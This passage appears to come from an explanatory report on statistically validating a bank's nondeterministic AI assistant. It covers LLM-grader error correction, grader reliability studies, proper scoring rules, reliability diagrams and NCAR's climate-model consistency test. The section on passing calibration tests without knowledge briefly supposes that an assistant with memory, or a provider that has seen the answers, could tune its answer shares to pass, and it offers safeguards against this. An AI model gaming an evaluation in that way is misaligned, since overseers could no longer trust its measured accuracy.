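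If the grader fails 4% of replies, the corrected rate is (0.04 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.88, or about 2.3%. Out of 10,000 replies, about 227 are actually bad. The grader catches 205 of them and also fails 195 good ones, so almost half of the failures it reports are false.

Such errors can make an acceptance test reject an assistant that meets the standard. Without them, the earlier test with 200 questions rejects an assistant with a true failure rate of 1%, the maximum allowed, about 5% of the time. This grader's specificity of 98% adds almost two percentage points to the measured failure rate, so the same assistant appears to fail 2.9% of the time, and the test rejects it about 69% of the time.

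The correction has its own uncertainty, because the bank only has estimates of the sensitivity and specificity. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes it. With n replies in the test, and human verdicts on m_0 good and m_1 bad replies, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/m_0 + θ² × sens(1 − sens)/m_1] / (sens + spec − 1)²

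Suppose the model grades 2,000 replies, and people have checked its verdicts on 100 good and 100 bad ones. The corrected rate is 2.3% plus or minus 3.2 percentage points, which is nearly useless. With 1,000 checked good replies instead of 100, the margin falls to 1.4 points. Checks on good replies matter more here because nearly all the replies are good, so a small error in the estimated specificity has a large effect. Under Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing up the human checks, people would check about eleven good replies for every bad one.

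If people are going to grade 1,100 replies anyway, the bank may do better without the model grader. Human verdicts on 1,100 randomly chosen replies would estimate a failure rate of 2.3% to within about 0.9 points. Lee and colleagues show that a corrected model grader has the greatest advantage when about half of the replies are good, and loses it when failures are rare. They tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two replies, and none gave a more precise estimate than the same number of human verdicts, though one did on an easier test. For a bank that allows 1% failures, a model grader may be more useful for finding suspicious replies for people to read than for estimating the failure rate.

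The formula also assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rates on the replies under test as on the replies that people checked. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a case where using the wrong error rates made the results worse. On a set of biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. By the grader's raw verdicts, Gemma was 12.7 points behind, and after a correction that used the same error rates for both models, it was 33 points behind. The grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers, with a sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 of 0.09, against 0.38 for Qwen's. Dividing by a number as small as 0.09 magnifies every error.

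Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident wrong answer, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points. Another method, PPI++, starts from the human verdicts and uses the grader only to adjust them. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points. A validator should therefore check the grader on replies from the system under test, and again when a new version arrives. No formula can correct for a grader that can barely tell good replies from bad ones.

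### How reliable model graders are

Model graders can agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a test of how well AI agents write software specifications, two people and several model graders checked replies against a list of criteria. The two people agreed on 89.6% of 852 verdicts, and a single model verdict agreed with a person's 89.9% of the time on average. The criteria were specific, which probably helped.

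Jain and colleagues found a much worse result on a more open task, giving students feedback on faulty programs. They used 14 models as graders and had experts check the feedback from six models. Most graders passed over 96% of the valid feedback but typically caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a grader that passed everything would have been right 92.5% of the time. A grader that caught 25% of the invalid feedback and passed 96% of the valid feedback would fail 5.6% of all feedback, which looks close to the true rate, but two thirds of the feedback it failed would be valid. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

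High agreement can therefore mean very little when most replies are good. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

If 3% of the bank's replies are bad and a grader passes every reply, it agrees with the experts on 97% of them. Chance agreement is also 97%, so kappa is 0. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found this pattern among safety graders, which agreed mainly because they labelled nearly everything safe.

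The largest of these studies, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models. On MT-Bench, a test in which the grader chooses the better of two replies, the best grader agreed with people 84.9% of the time, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.51. Part of this gap may be due to ties, which the 84.9% figure leaves out. Performance on one test was also a poor predictor of performance on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, whose items have objectively correct answers.

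A language model used as a grader can also give different verdicts on different runs. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to compare the same pairs of replies 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that pair. The test was small and difficult, with only 29 pairs of closely matched replies. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the two replies between repeats, so some of the changes may reflect a preference for whichever came first. Newer graders have that preference too. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order was reversed.

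A grader can be consistent and still grade badly. Norman and colleagues found two models that gave nearly the same verdicts each time they repeated the grading, but clearly favoured replies in one position. Swapping the order of the replies would reveal this fault even though repeating the grading would not.

Using several graders helps less than it seems to, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as graders. Each was 91% to 93% accurate on one test, but their errors had an average correlation, ρ, of 0.56. The number of independent graders that would carry the same amount of information as n correlated ones is roughly

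n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The three models are equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, independent graders. A majority vote raised accuracy only to 93.3%. If all three pass a reply, the bank should not count this as three separate confirmations.

All of these studies compare graders with people, so the results depend on which people are used. When Narayanan scored the 1,600 summaries with a model grader, its scores correlated at 0.55 with the experts' ratings and at 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. A larger grader improved agreement only with the experts. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) warns that combining the verdicts of people who disagree into a single label can make a model grader appear to match or beat humans. The bank's deadline has one right answer, but more than one verdict may be reasonable on whether a reply is polite or clear. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems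 under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) found that common validation methods, which ignore this, selected a grader that performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for it.

The bank therefore has to validate the grader as well as the assistant. Informa Connect recommends a separate validation file for the grader, with defined criteria, comparisons with expert reviews and a record of changes. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock et al., 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, proposes a statistical model that jointly estimates the grader's biases, such as a preference for longer replies, and the performance of the system under test. A new version of the grader can change the measured failure rate even if the assistant stays the same. If the bank keeps its human-graded replies, it can run the new grader on them to estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity without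 paying people to grade the replies again.

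## Scoring answer frequencies against known outcomes

Suppose the bank has records of 1,000 past payments and knows whether the customer could dispute each one. The validator asks the assistant about each payment 20 times and classifies each reply as yes or no. If 14 of the 20 replies for a payment are yes, the validator can treat that as a forecast of a 70% chance that the customer can dispute it. Weather forecasters have long compared forecasts like this with what happened, and most of their methods apply here.

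### Calibration and sharpness

Forecasts are calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. In *Verification*, Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017) define calibration more generally, calling a forecast calibrated if the observation is indistinguishable from a random draw from the forecast distribution.

A calibrated forecast can still be useless. Suppose customers can dispute 60% of all payments. An assistant that says yes in 60% of runs, whatever the payment, is calibrated but gives a customer no information about their particular payment. A better assistant says yes in 90% of runs for six payments out of ten and in 15% of runs for the other four, and customers can dispute 90% of the first group and 15% of the second. Both assistants are calibrated, but the second is sharper, meaning that its forecasts are closer to a definite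 yes or no. Sharpness alone is not enough, because an assistant that is always certain is as sharp as possible even when it is wrong. Forecasters therefore aim for the sharpest forecast that stays calibrated.

*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) describes how much information a calibrated forecaster can withhold. For a broad class of processes, forecasts pass a calibration test in the long run only if they are truthful or are averages of truthful forecasts. The first assistant's forecast is such an average, since 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 15% = 60%.

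### The Brier score

The Brier score measures calibration and sharpness together. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability, p, and the outcome, y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (p − y)²

If a model is asked 20 times whether a customer can dispute a payment and says yes 14 times, the share of yes answers, p, is 0.70. The score is the squared difference between p and the correct answer, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the customer can dispute the payment, the score is 0.30², or 0.09. If not, it is 0.70², or 0.49. A lower score is better. The validator averages the scores over all the payments.

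The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the true probability. If that probability is q, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q. Some other reasonable-looking scores lack this property. If the score were the absolute difference between p and y, a forecaster who knew that the true probability was 70% could improve their average score from 0.42 to 0.30 by exaggerating to 100%. Under the Brier score, the assistant that always gives 60% averages 0.24 and the sharper one averages 0.105.

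These figures assume that the validator knows exactly how often the assistant says yes. A share from 20 runs varies by chance, which makes the score slightly worse on average. Ferro, in *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts*, gives a correction for the number of runs, m, where s is the share that say yes:

adjusted score = (s − y)² − s(1 − s)/(m − 1)

For 14 yeses out of 20 and a payment that the customer can dispute, this is 0.09 − 0.70 × 0.30/19, or about 0.079.

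The correction is small here, but without it the score favours overconfident models. In Ferro's simplest example, an event happens 25% of the time and each forecast is a single run. A model that never predicts the event averages 0.25, which beats the 0.375 averaged by a model that predicts it at random 25% of the time, as it should. With four runs per forecast, a model gets the best uncorrected score by predicting the event 17% of the time, and with eight runs, 21%. The problem is worse for rare events. If an event happens 1% of the time and the validator draws 50 runs, a model scores best by never predicting it. The corrected score removes this incentive. Oddly, it also gives 19 correct runs out of 20 a score of zero, the same as 20 out of 20, but Ferro shows that a fair score has to allow this.

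The correction also requires independent runs. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods* (Roberts, 2026) shows that when software adjusts the members of a weather ensemble together, the corrected score can improve even though the forecasts become less reliable, with too much spread. A validator should therefore do each run in a separate session. If the assistant lists 20 answers in one reply, the later ones depend on the earlier ones.

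### Scoring numbers

Some answers are numbers, such as how many days a refund will take. The usual score for these is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, use to compare weather models. It has two equivalent forms:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

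In the first form, F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome y will be at most x, and 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 if y is at most x and 0 otherwise. The integral adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold x. In the second form, X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The score is the average distance from the draws to the outcome, minus half the average distance between two draws.

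Suppose four runs give refund times of 4, 6, 6 and 8 days, and the refund takes 7. The average error is 1.5 days, and two different runs are 2 days apart on average. The CRPS is the average error minus half the average distance between runs, which is 1.5 − 1, or 0.5 days. This includes the correction for a small number of runs. The uncorrected score is 0.75 days, because it also counts each run's distance of zero from itself. If all four runs had given 6 days, the score would have been 1 day, because every run would have been wrong by 1 day and there would have been no spread to subtract.

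Proper scores can rank forecasters wrongly by chance. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen simulated five forecasters, one of which used the true distribution. In one test with 1,000 forecasts, the CRPS ranked that forecaster third. With a million forecasts, the ranking was correct. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen recommend reporting confidence intervals and using more than one score.

### Reliability diagrams

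A reliability diagram shows what kind of mistake a model makes, which an average score doesn't. To build one, the validator sorts the 1,000 payments into groups by the share of runs that produced a yes. For each group, the validator works out the average share of yes answers and the percentage of payments that customers could actually dispute. Suppose the results are as follows.

| Share of runs that say yes | Payments | Average share | Customer could dispute |
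|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20% | 200 | 8% | 18% |
| 20% to 40% | 100 | 30% | 36% |
| 40% to 60% | 100 | 50% | 51% |
| 60% to 80% | 200 | 71% | 62% |
| Over 80% | 400 | 94% | 80% |

The validator plots the last column against the one before it. Calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal. Here the line is flatter than the diagonal because the assistant is overconfident, with shares closer to 0% and 100% than the outcomes justify. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the two columns weighted by the number of payments, is 10.1 percentage points.

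Using few runs also flattens the line, even for a perfect forecaster. Suppose a calibrated model says yes with a probability of 90% for half of the payments and 50% for the other half, and the validator draws five runs for each payment. All five runs say yes for 59% of the first half and 3% of the second. The model appears to forecast 100% for these payments, but customers can dispute only 88% of them. Spaeth and Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates*, found this effect in simulated weather forecasts that were perfectly reliable by design. The line was close to the diagonal with 250 ensemble members, but clearly too flat with 51 or 11.

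Spaeth and Roberts also show that forecasters can calculate the expected flattening from the ensemble alone. The expected slope is the variance of the model's true probabilities divided by the variance of the measured shares, which is larger because it includes chance variation. With the bank's 20 runs per payment, the expected slope is about 0.94, but the slope in the table is about 0.71, so most of the overconfidence comes from the model rather than from chance variation in the shares.

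### Rank histograms

For numerical answers, a rank histogram shows whether the runs have the right spread. The validator sorts the runs for one case and finds where the outcome falls among them. The four refund estimates of 4, 6, 6 and 8 days create five slots: one below all the estimates, three between neighboring estimates, and one above them all. The refund actually took 7 days, which falls in the fourth slot. The validator repeats this for many refunds and counts how often the outcome lands in each slot. If the outcome equals one or more of the runs, which is common with round numbers, the validator breaks the tie at random.

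If the forecasts are calibrated, the outcome behaves like one more run and is equally likely to land in any slot, so the histogram is flat. A U shape means the outcome often falls outside all the runs, so the runs have too little spread. A hump in the middle means they have too much. A slope means the runs are biased. For example, if most outcomes land in the low slots, the runs are too high.

The probability integral transform, or PIT, extends this to forecasts that give a full probability distribution. It is F(y), the probability the forecast gave to an outcome no higher than the real one, y. If a forecast gives an 80% chance that the refund will arrive within 7 days and it takes exactly 7, the PIT value is 0.8. For calibrated forecasts, PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and departures from a flat histogram mean the same things as before.

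A flat histogram does not prove that forecasts are useful. A forecaster who gives every customer the bank's long-run distribution of refund times will also get one. Small samples can also hide faults. In Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen's simulation, only the worst forecaster could be identified by eye from 1,000 cases.

*Flood forecasting using a physics-guided conditional denoising diffusion probabilistic model* (Sallam, Coe and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of too little spread. The model turns random noise into a map of flood depths for a river basin near Chicago. The researchers ran it 20 times per storm and compared the results with a detailed physical simulation, not with measured floods. In a well-calibrated ensemble, the typical spread of the runs matches the typical error of their average. In the three versions of this model, the spread was only 0.35, 0.45 and 0.73 times the error,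 and all three rank histograms were U-shaped. In the version with the least spread, 33% of the reference depths were below all 20 runs, compared with the 4.8% expected from a flat histogram, so that version also predicted too much water.

Going from 5 to 20 runs changed the CRPS by less than 2%, so more runs would not have helped much. Sallam and colleagues explain that the runs differed only in their random noise, while the rainfall and other inputs stayed the same. Repeated runs of a language model on one prompt have the same limitation, because a mistake the model learned in training can appear in every run.

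### Whether agreement predicts correctness

Researchers have tested this by asking a language model the same question many times, where the correct answer is known. They usually group the replies by meaning, take the most common answer to each question, and check whether, for example, answers given in 80% of runs are right about 80% of the time.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) found that nearly all base models, including small ones, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Base models have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The team ran over 650 experiments on models from several families, with 50 runs per question at a temperature of 1, on two sets of maths problems and two sets of factual questions.

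Their explanation is that base models learn by minimising a penalty that is itself a proper scoring rule. If a model assigned 70% probability to answers that were right only 60% of the time, lowering that probability would reduce the penalty, so training should make this easy improvement. The argument assumes that the model can estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer.

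Most assistants don't meet these conditions, because developers train them further to produce replies that score well with people or automatic graders. Many of the assistant models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested were overconfident. In one family, a version trained to imitate good replies stayed fairly well calibrated, but a version further trained on preferences between replies did not. Working through a problem step by step also made models poorly calibrated on maths, and sometimes underconfident. For some base models, the most common answer was almost always right, even though a much smaller share of runs gave it.

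*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found much worse results on hard questions. In a graduate course, 53 students tested three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on four-option, graduate-level science questions and on competition maths, with 50 runs per question. The rank correlation between agreement among runs and whether the majority answer was correct ranged from 0.20 to 0.59.

The full GPT-4.1 was the most consistent on the science questions, with 89% of its runs agreeing on average, but its majority answer was right only 48% of the time. Even when at least 80% of runs agreed, the answer was wrong 48% of the time. On 28% of the questions, the model was confidently wrong for every student who tried them. Some of these errors may be due to the answer keys, since a few seem to be wrong. Part of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1 kept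 the same majority answer on only 56% of a sample of 48 questions.

Ding found a similar pattern in Anthropic models newer than GPT-4.1, in a smaller check with 10 runs per question. When at least 80% of runs agreed, Claude Opus 4.7 was wrong 36% of the time and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong 20% of the time. Of the 14 questions that both GPT-4.1 and Sonnet got wrong, they chose the same wrong option on 10, about twice as many as expected by chance. Agreement between models from different companies is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right.

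Models can also repeat wrong answers consistently on easier questions. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models 100 trivia questions and drew three extra answers to each. Ranking answers by their agreement with the extra ones would place a random right answer above a random wrong one 77% of the time for one model and 79% for the other, where chance is 50%. But all three extra answers agreed with the wrong one for four of the first model's nine errors and two of the second's eight. Asking the models how confident they were worked better, at 96% and 94%. These figures are rough because the models made so few errors, and stated confidence had no clear advantage on Ding's harder questions.

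Agreement also depends on temperature. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), raising the temperature from 0.2 to 2.0 cut a forecasting model's agreement from 66% to 30%, though its accuracy stayed near 37% up to a temperature of about 1.6.

Developers can sometimes correct poorly calibrated percentages. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that models trained on human feedback were poorly calibrated on several tests, but that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes training models so that their runs agree more when the answer is right. The bank could also use its reliability diagram to convert a share of 94% into a probability of 80%. But this conversion cannot separate right answers from wrong ones that the model repeats just as often. If GPT-4.1's high-agreement answers all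 became forecasts of 52%, the forecasts would be calibrated on average but almost useless for deciding which answers to trust.

### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

Theory also limits what calibration can prove. *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) traces the calibration test for forecasters to the statistician Philip Dawid, who showed that a true expert never fails it. In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that someone who knows nothing about the subject can also pass. *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) explains that a forecaster who chooses forecasts partly at random can become calibrated on any sequence of outcomes.

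One way to do this is to use past errors. Suppose it has rained too often on days when the forecaster said 40% and too rarely on days when the forecaster said 50%. The forecaster picks one of these two forecasts at random. If the choice is 50%, rain improves the record, and if it is 40%, a dry day does. With the right odds of picking each forecast, the forecaster can keep the errors from building up, whatever the weather does, and the average error shrinks towards zero over many days.

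Alvaro Sandroni extended the result in 2003. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) summarises it as showing that no test that always passes true experts can also fail every forecaster who randomises in this way. This limit depends on what the tester can see. *A nonmanipulable test* constructs a test that such forecasters cannot cheat, but standard calibration tests, which use only forecasts and outcomes, can still be manipulated. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* also describes a test that checks outcomes against every forecaster's predictions at once, which an ignorant forecaster will almost always fail if a true expert also takes part. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) instead tests forecasters by whether they will accept a contract that pays according to the outcome.

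Foster and Vohra's forecaster must see each outcome before making the next forecast and adjust its strategy in response. The outcome also must not depend on the forecaster's latest random choice. A fixed language model that answers each question in a new session has no record of past outcomes, so it can't adapt this way. The validator can check this by asking the questions in a different order and drawing new runs, since the answer shares should stay the same apart from chance.

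The strategy becomes possible again if the assistant remembers earlier sessions or if the provider updates it during the test. A provider that has seen the answers could also tune the shares to match them, so the validator should keep the answers secret until all the runs are complete. Resampling can show very precisely that the assistant says yes 70% of the time for one payment, but that payment has only one true answer, so the validator needs many payments to judge whether the 70% is accurate.

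A fixed model can also pass without any clever strategy. The assistant that says yes in 60% of runs for every payment passes just by matching the overall rate. *JevBench* (Feng, 2026) reports a similar weakness in a test of coherence, which checks whether a model's probabilities are consistent with one another, for example whether the probabilities of a statement and its opposite add up to one. A reference model that ignored the question and gave every answer the same probability scored 89.4, while the best of 21 real models scored 83.9.

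The bank can guard against this by comparing the assistant with a reference forecaster that knows only the overall rate. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen describe a skill score that is 0 for a forecaster no better than the reference and 1 for a perfect one. With Brier scores, it is 1 minus the ratio of the assistant's score to the reference's. The assistant that always gives 60% gets 0, and the sharper one gets 1 − 0.105/0.24, or about 0.56.

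## How climate modellers accept a program without identical output

Climate modellers have had a working test for this kind of problem since 2015. The US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) leads development of the Community Earth System Model (CESM), which simulates the atmosphere, oceans, land and ice. Two runs of the same version on the same machine, with the same settings, produce bit-for-bit identical output. But a new supercomputer or a new compiler (software that translates code into machine instructions) can round some numbers differently. The simulated atmosphere is chaotic, so these tiny differences soon grow into different weather. Modellers then have to decide whether the program still simulates the same climate or the change introduced an error.

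*A new ensemble-based consistency test for the Community Earth System Model* (Baker, Hammerling and colleagues, 2015) describes how NCAR used to decide whether to accept the model on a new machine. Scientists typically ran it for 400 simulated years, compared the results with those from a trusted machine, and asked a senior climate scientist to approve them. This took a lot of computing time and depended heavily on personal judgement. There is also no simple definition of a "climate-changing" difference, according to *New tools for verifying CESM simulation output*, from NCAR's computing laboratory, CISL. Baker and colleagues therefore used a statistical test to check whether runs of the new configuration could be distinguished from runs of the accepted one.

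### How the test works

NCAR's engineers first run the accepted version 151 times on a trusted machine, each time for one simulated year. The runs differ only in the atmosphere's starting temperature, by about a hundred-trillionth of a degree. That is enough to give each run different weather, but the climate should stay the same.

The atmosphere part of the model writes out 134 variables, such as cloud cover and rainfall. The test drops 14 that are redundant or never vary, and averages each of the other 120 over the whole globe and year, so that each run becomes a list of 120 numbers. It then standardises each number by subtracting the ensemble's mean for that variable and dividing by the ensemble's standard deviation. A value of 2 means two standard deviations above the ensemble's mean for every variable, whatever its units.

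Many of these variables rise and fall together, so checking them one by one would count the same fault several times. Principal component analysis avoids this by replacing the 120 variables with 120 weighted sums of them, called principal components, which are uncorrelated across the ensemble. The first component accounts for about 21% of the variation between runs and the second for about 17%. The test uses the first 50 components. Components can also reveal odd combinations of values that might each be normal on their own. *The ensemble consistency test* (Price-Broncucia, Baker and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a run with heavy rain and no clouds.

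To check a new configuration, a user runs it three times, each for one simulated year. The test software turns each run into 50 component scores, using the ensemble's means, standard deviations and weights. A score is out of range if it is more than two standard deviations from the ensemble's mean. The configuration fails if at least three components are each out of range in at least two of the three runs.

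### Where the false alarm rate comes from

A simpler rule that failed any run with a single score out of range would reject an unchanged model 90% of the time. An unchanged model has a 4.55% chance of being out of range on any one component in any one run, and there are 50 components.

Baker and colleagues tried many combinations of settings in simulations and chose one that rejected an unchanged model 0.5% of the time. They kept the rate low in case their ensemble didn't include all the harmless variation they wanted to accept.

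The rate can also be calculated if the scores follow a bell curve and the ensemble gives their spread exactly. Let r be the chance that a given component is out of range in one run, and p the chance that it is out of range in at least two of three runs. Φ(−2) is the share of a bell curve that lies more than two standard deviations below the mean, and C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k components from 50.

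r = 2 × Φ(−2) = 0.0455

p = 3r²(1 − r) + r³ = 0.0060

false alarm rate = 1 − Σ_{k=0}^{2} C(50, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(50−k) = 0.0035

On average, only 0.3 of the 50 components will be out of range in two or more runs. *Contained Chaos* (Hammerling, 2023) gives the exact probability of three or more such components as 0.3466%, slightly below the 0.5% found in simulations.

The false-positive rate applies to one use of the test. NCAR runs the test for new test releases on every supported machine and compiler, and a single failure can delay the release. With twelve such platforms and a rate of 0.5% on each, about 6% of releases with no faults would fail on at least one platform by chance.

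### What the test caught and missed

Baker and colleagues checked the test on changes that should be harmless, changes that should alter the climate, and changes whose effect they didn't know.

| Change | Components out of range in at least two runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Five changes of compiler, optimisation or threading | 0 to 2 | Pass |
| Ten changes to physical settings | 9 to 45 | Fail |
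| A change to horizontal diffusion | 1 | Pass |
| Six other supercomputer configurations | 0 or 1 | Pass |
| Three other supercomputers | 4 or 5 | Fail |
| A newer compiler with aggressive optimisation | 38 | Fail |
| New sea ice code, with three compilers | 19 or 20 | Fail |

The test caught ten of the eleven deliberate changes to the physics, including one that lowered a dust emissions setting by less than a fifth. It missed the change to diffusion, which mainly affects small-scale events and extremes such as heavy rain. Averaging over the globe and the year hides these effects.

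The developers of the new sea ice code believed that it would leave the climate unchanged, and their own tests had found nothing wrong with it. After the failure, they found and fixed several errors. The model also failed an early version of the test on Mira, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory, but passed on every other machine. The cause was a bug in the cloud code that appeared only on machines that store the bytes of a number in the opposite order, and Mira was the only such machine in use. The team never found the cause of the failure with the aggressive compiler, and judged it quicker to avoid that compiler.

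The three supercomputers that narrowly failed were harder to judge. The team repeated the test on two of them, Mira and Blue Waters, eight times each and against four ensembles, and got a mixture of passes and fails. The 151 accepted runs all came from one machine and one compiler, so they may have contained too little harmless variation. Later work by some of the same researchers found that the test classified changes more accurately when the ensemble mixed runs from three compilers. Similarly, if a bank collected all its accepted replies at 3 a.m., the effects of normal daytime traffic might look like a fault.

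Dalmasso, Vincent and colleagues (2020), in *HECT*, criticise the test for discarding information twice, first by averaging and then by keeping only some of the components, which reduces its power. They propose training a classifier to tell accepted runs from new ones using much more detailed data, such as maps. If the classifier does better than chance, the two configurations differ. Their paper describes planned experiments but reports no results, so it doesn't establish how much power the classifier would add.

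### Bringing a new supercomputer into service

NCAR used the test to check its supercomputer Cheyenne against an accepted ensemble from its predecessor, Yellowstone. The test was built for such decisions, but a failure can take a lot of work to diagnose. *Making root cause analysis feasible for large code bases* (Milroy, Baker and colleagues, 2019) explains that the test does not show what went wrong in a program of 1.5 million lines. Hammerling describes one move to a new machine where the model failed and more than ten people spent several months finding out why.

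The cause was an instruction called fused multiply-add. A chip normally rounds after multiplying two numbers and again after adding a third. The fused instruction does both steps and rounds only once, so it should be slightly more accurate. Nobody yet knows exactly how it shifts the model's results.

Price-Broncucia and colleagues ran into the same problem when they moved a different atmosphere model, MPAS-A, from Cheyenne to another NCAR machine, Derecho. They made 30 runs and applied the test to all 4,060 possible sets of three. With Derecho's default settings, 88% of the sets failed, compared with 0.1% with the fused instruction turned off. The change in rounding affected the results about as much as altering a physical setting by 1% to 10%. The test correctly detected a difference in the results, but the version it rejected may have been the better one.

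### Five simulated hours instead of a year

*Nine time steps* (Milroy, Baker and colleagues, 2018) shortened each run from a simulated year to nine steps, or about five simulated hours. This cut the computing needed for a run by a factor of about 70. By the ninth step, most variables had spread out measurably but not too far, although many modellers had thought such short runs would be too erratic to use. The short test uses values at that step instead of yearly averages, and an ensemble of 350 runs.

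The short test agreed with the yearly test on nearly all ordinary changes and was better at catching small ones. It clearly detected the change to diffusion, for which the yearly test rejected only 33% of sets of three runs. When the team made bare glacier ice absorb all sunlight, which affected 0.36% of the model's grid cells, the short test rejected 96% of sets and the yearly test 13%. Because it is more sensitive, the short test also rejects the model after a swap of random number generators, which makes no detectable difference over a year. Milroy and colleagues therefore recommend starting with the short test and running the yearly one only if the model fails.

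Faults that the yearly test catches but the short test misses were so rare that the team had to invent them. In one, they made all surfaces north of 57 degrees absorb all sunlight. The simulation starts on 1 January, when those regions are almost completely dark, so the fault had no sunlight to act on for the first five hours. A validator's test of a language model can similarly miss faults that affect only topics its questions leave out.

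### Extending the test to another model

For years the test's settings were tailored to CESM. Price-Broncucia and colleagues developed a procedure for choosing settings for any similar model and tried it on MPAS-A. They made 430 trial runs, ten for each of its 43 usable variables. The number of variables that didn't follow a bell curve stopped falling after 12 steps, so they chose that run length. The first 26 components covered 95% of the variation, and 200 runs were enough to keep the measured false alarm rate below 0.5%.

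With these settings, five harmless changes failed in 0.1% to 0.44% of sets, while changing any of four physical settings by 10% in either direction failed every time. The team also rewrote a short piece of code in two ways, one correct and one with an off-by-one error, a common mistake in which a program counts one step too many or too few. Ordinary comparisons showed almost no difference between the two versions. For example, wind speed typically differed from the original by 0.12430 in the correct version and 0.12436 in the faulty one. The consistency test failed 0.22% of sets from the correct version and 100% from the faulty one.

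The ensemble has to be large because the test uses it to estimate each component's spread. With too few runs, principal component analysis overestimates the spread of the largest components and underestimates that of the smallest. The accepted range is then too wide for the largest components, so the test misses some real faults, and too narrow for the smallest, so it also rejects some unchanged models.

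CESM eventually became too large for the test's original settings. By version 2.3, its atmosphere part had 275 usable variables, compared with 108 when Milroy and colleagues designed the short test, and the test needed 130 components to cover 95% of the variation. More components give an unchanged model more chances to fail. Under the formula above, the old limit of two standard deviations would have a false alarm rate of about 4.4%. Price-Broncucia and colleagues widened the limit to 2.24 standard deviations, which lowers the calculated rate to 0.2% and leaves room for estimation errors. Even with the wider limit, the measured rate fell to 0.5% only with an ensemble of about 1,800 runs. The engineers need to make these runs only when they replace the accepted version, and a user still needs only three runs.

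### What carries over to language models

Suppose a provider plans to move the bank's assistant, otherwise unchanged, to new chips. Before the move, the bank could ask the assistant the same 500 questions in each of 200 rounds. For each round it would calculate several averages, such as the share of replies without a correct deadline, the share of refusals and the average length. These averages would take the place of the climate variables. After the move, three more rounds would be enough for a test. The bank would therefore need 100,000 replies before the move and 1,500 after it, and it could reuse the first set for later moves.

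The bank could fix the rule in advance and check its false alarm rate by repeatedly testing three of the accepted rounds against the others. It should not copy CESM's rule unchanged, because with ten components instead of 50, the false alarm rate would be about 0.003%, and the test would needlessly lose power to detect real differences.

Other features of the climate test are harder to reproduce. A climate model outputs the same physical quantities every time, whereas the bank has to choose what to measure and use a grader to measure it. Price-Broncucia and colleagues warn that even for climate models, the test depends on having output variables that represent the model's behaviour well.

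CESM's test also uses one standard set-up with almost identical starting states, while a bank's customers can ask anything. This difference matters because the parts of an atmosphere are so tightly linked that most faults soon affect nearly every variable, whereas a language model can start giving the wrong deadline for one type of payment without changing any of its other answers. Suppose each of the 500 questions fails 5% of the time, and one of them then starts failing every time. The average failure rate rises by only 0.2 percentage points, while its normal standard deviation between rounds is about 1 point. The bank would probably miss the change unless it also compared replies question by question. NCAR's researchers took a similar approach for the ocean, comparing each location with its own normal range because averaging had hidden real changes.

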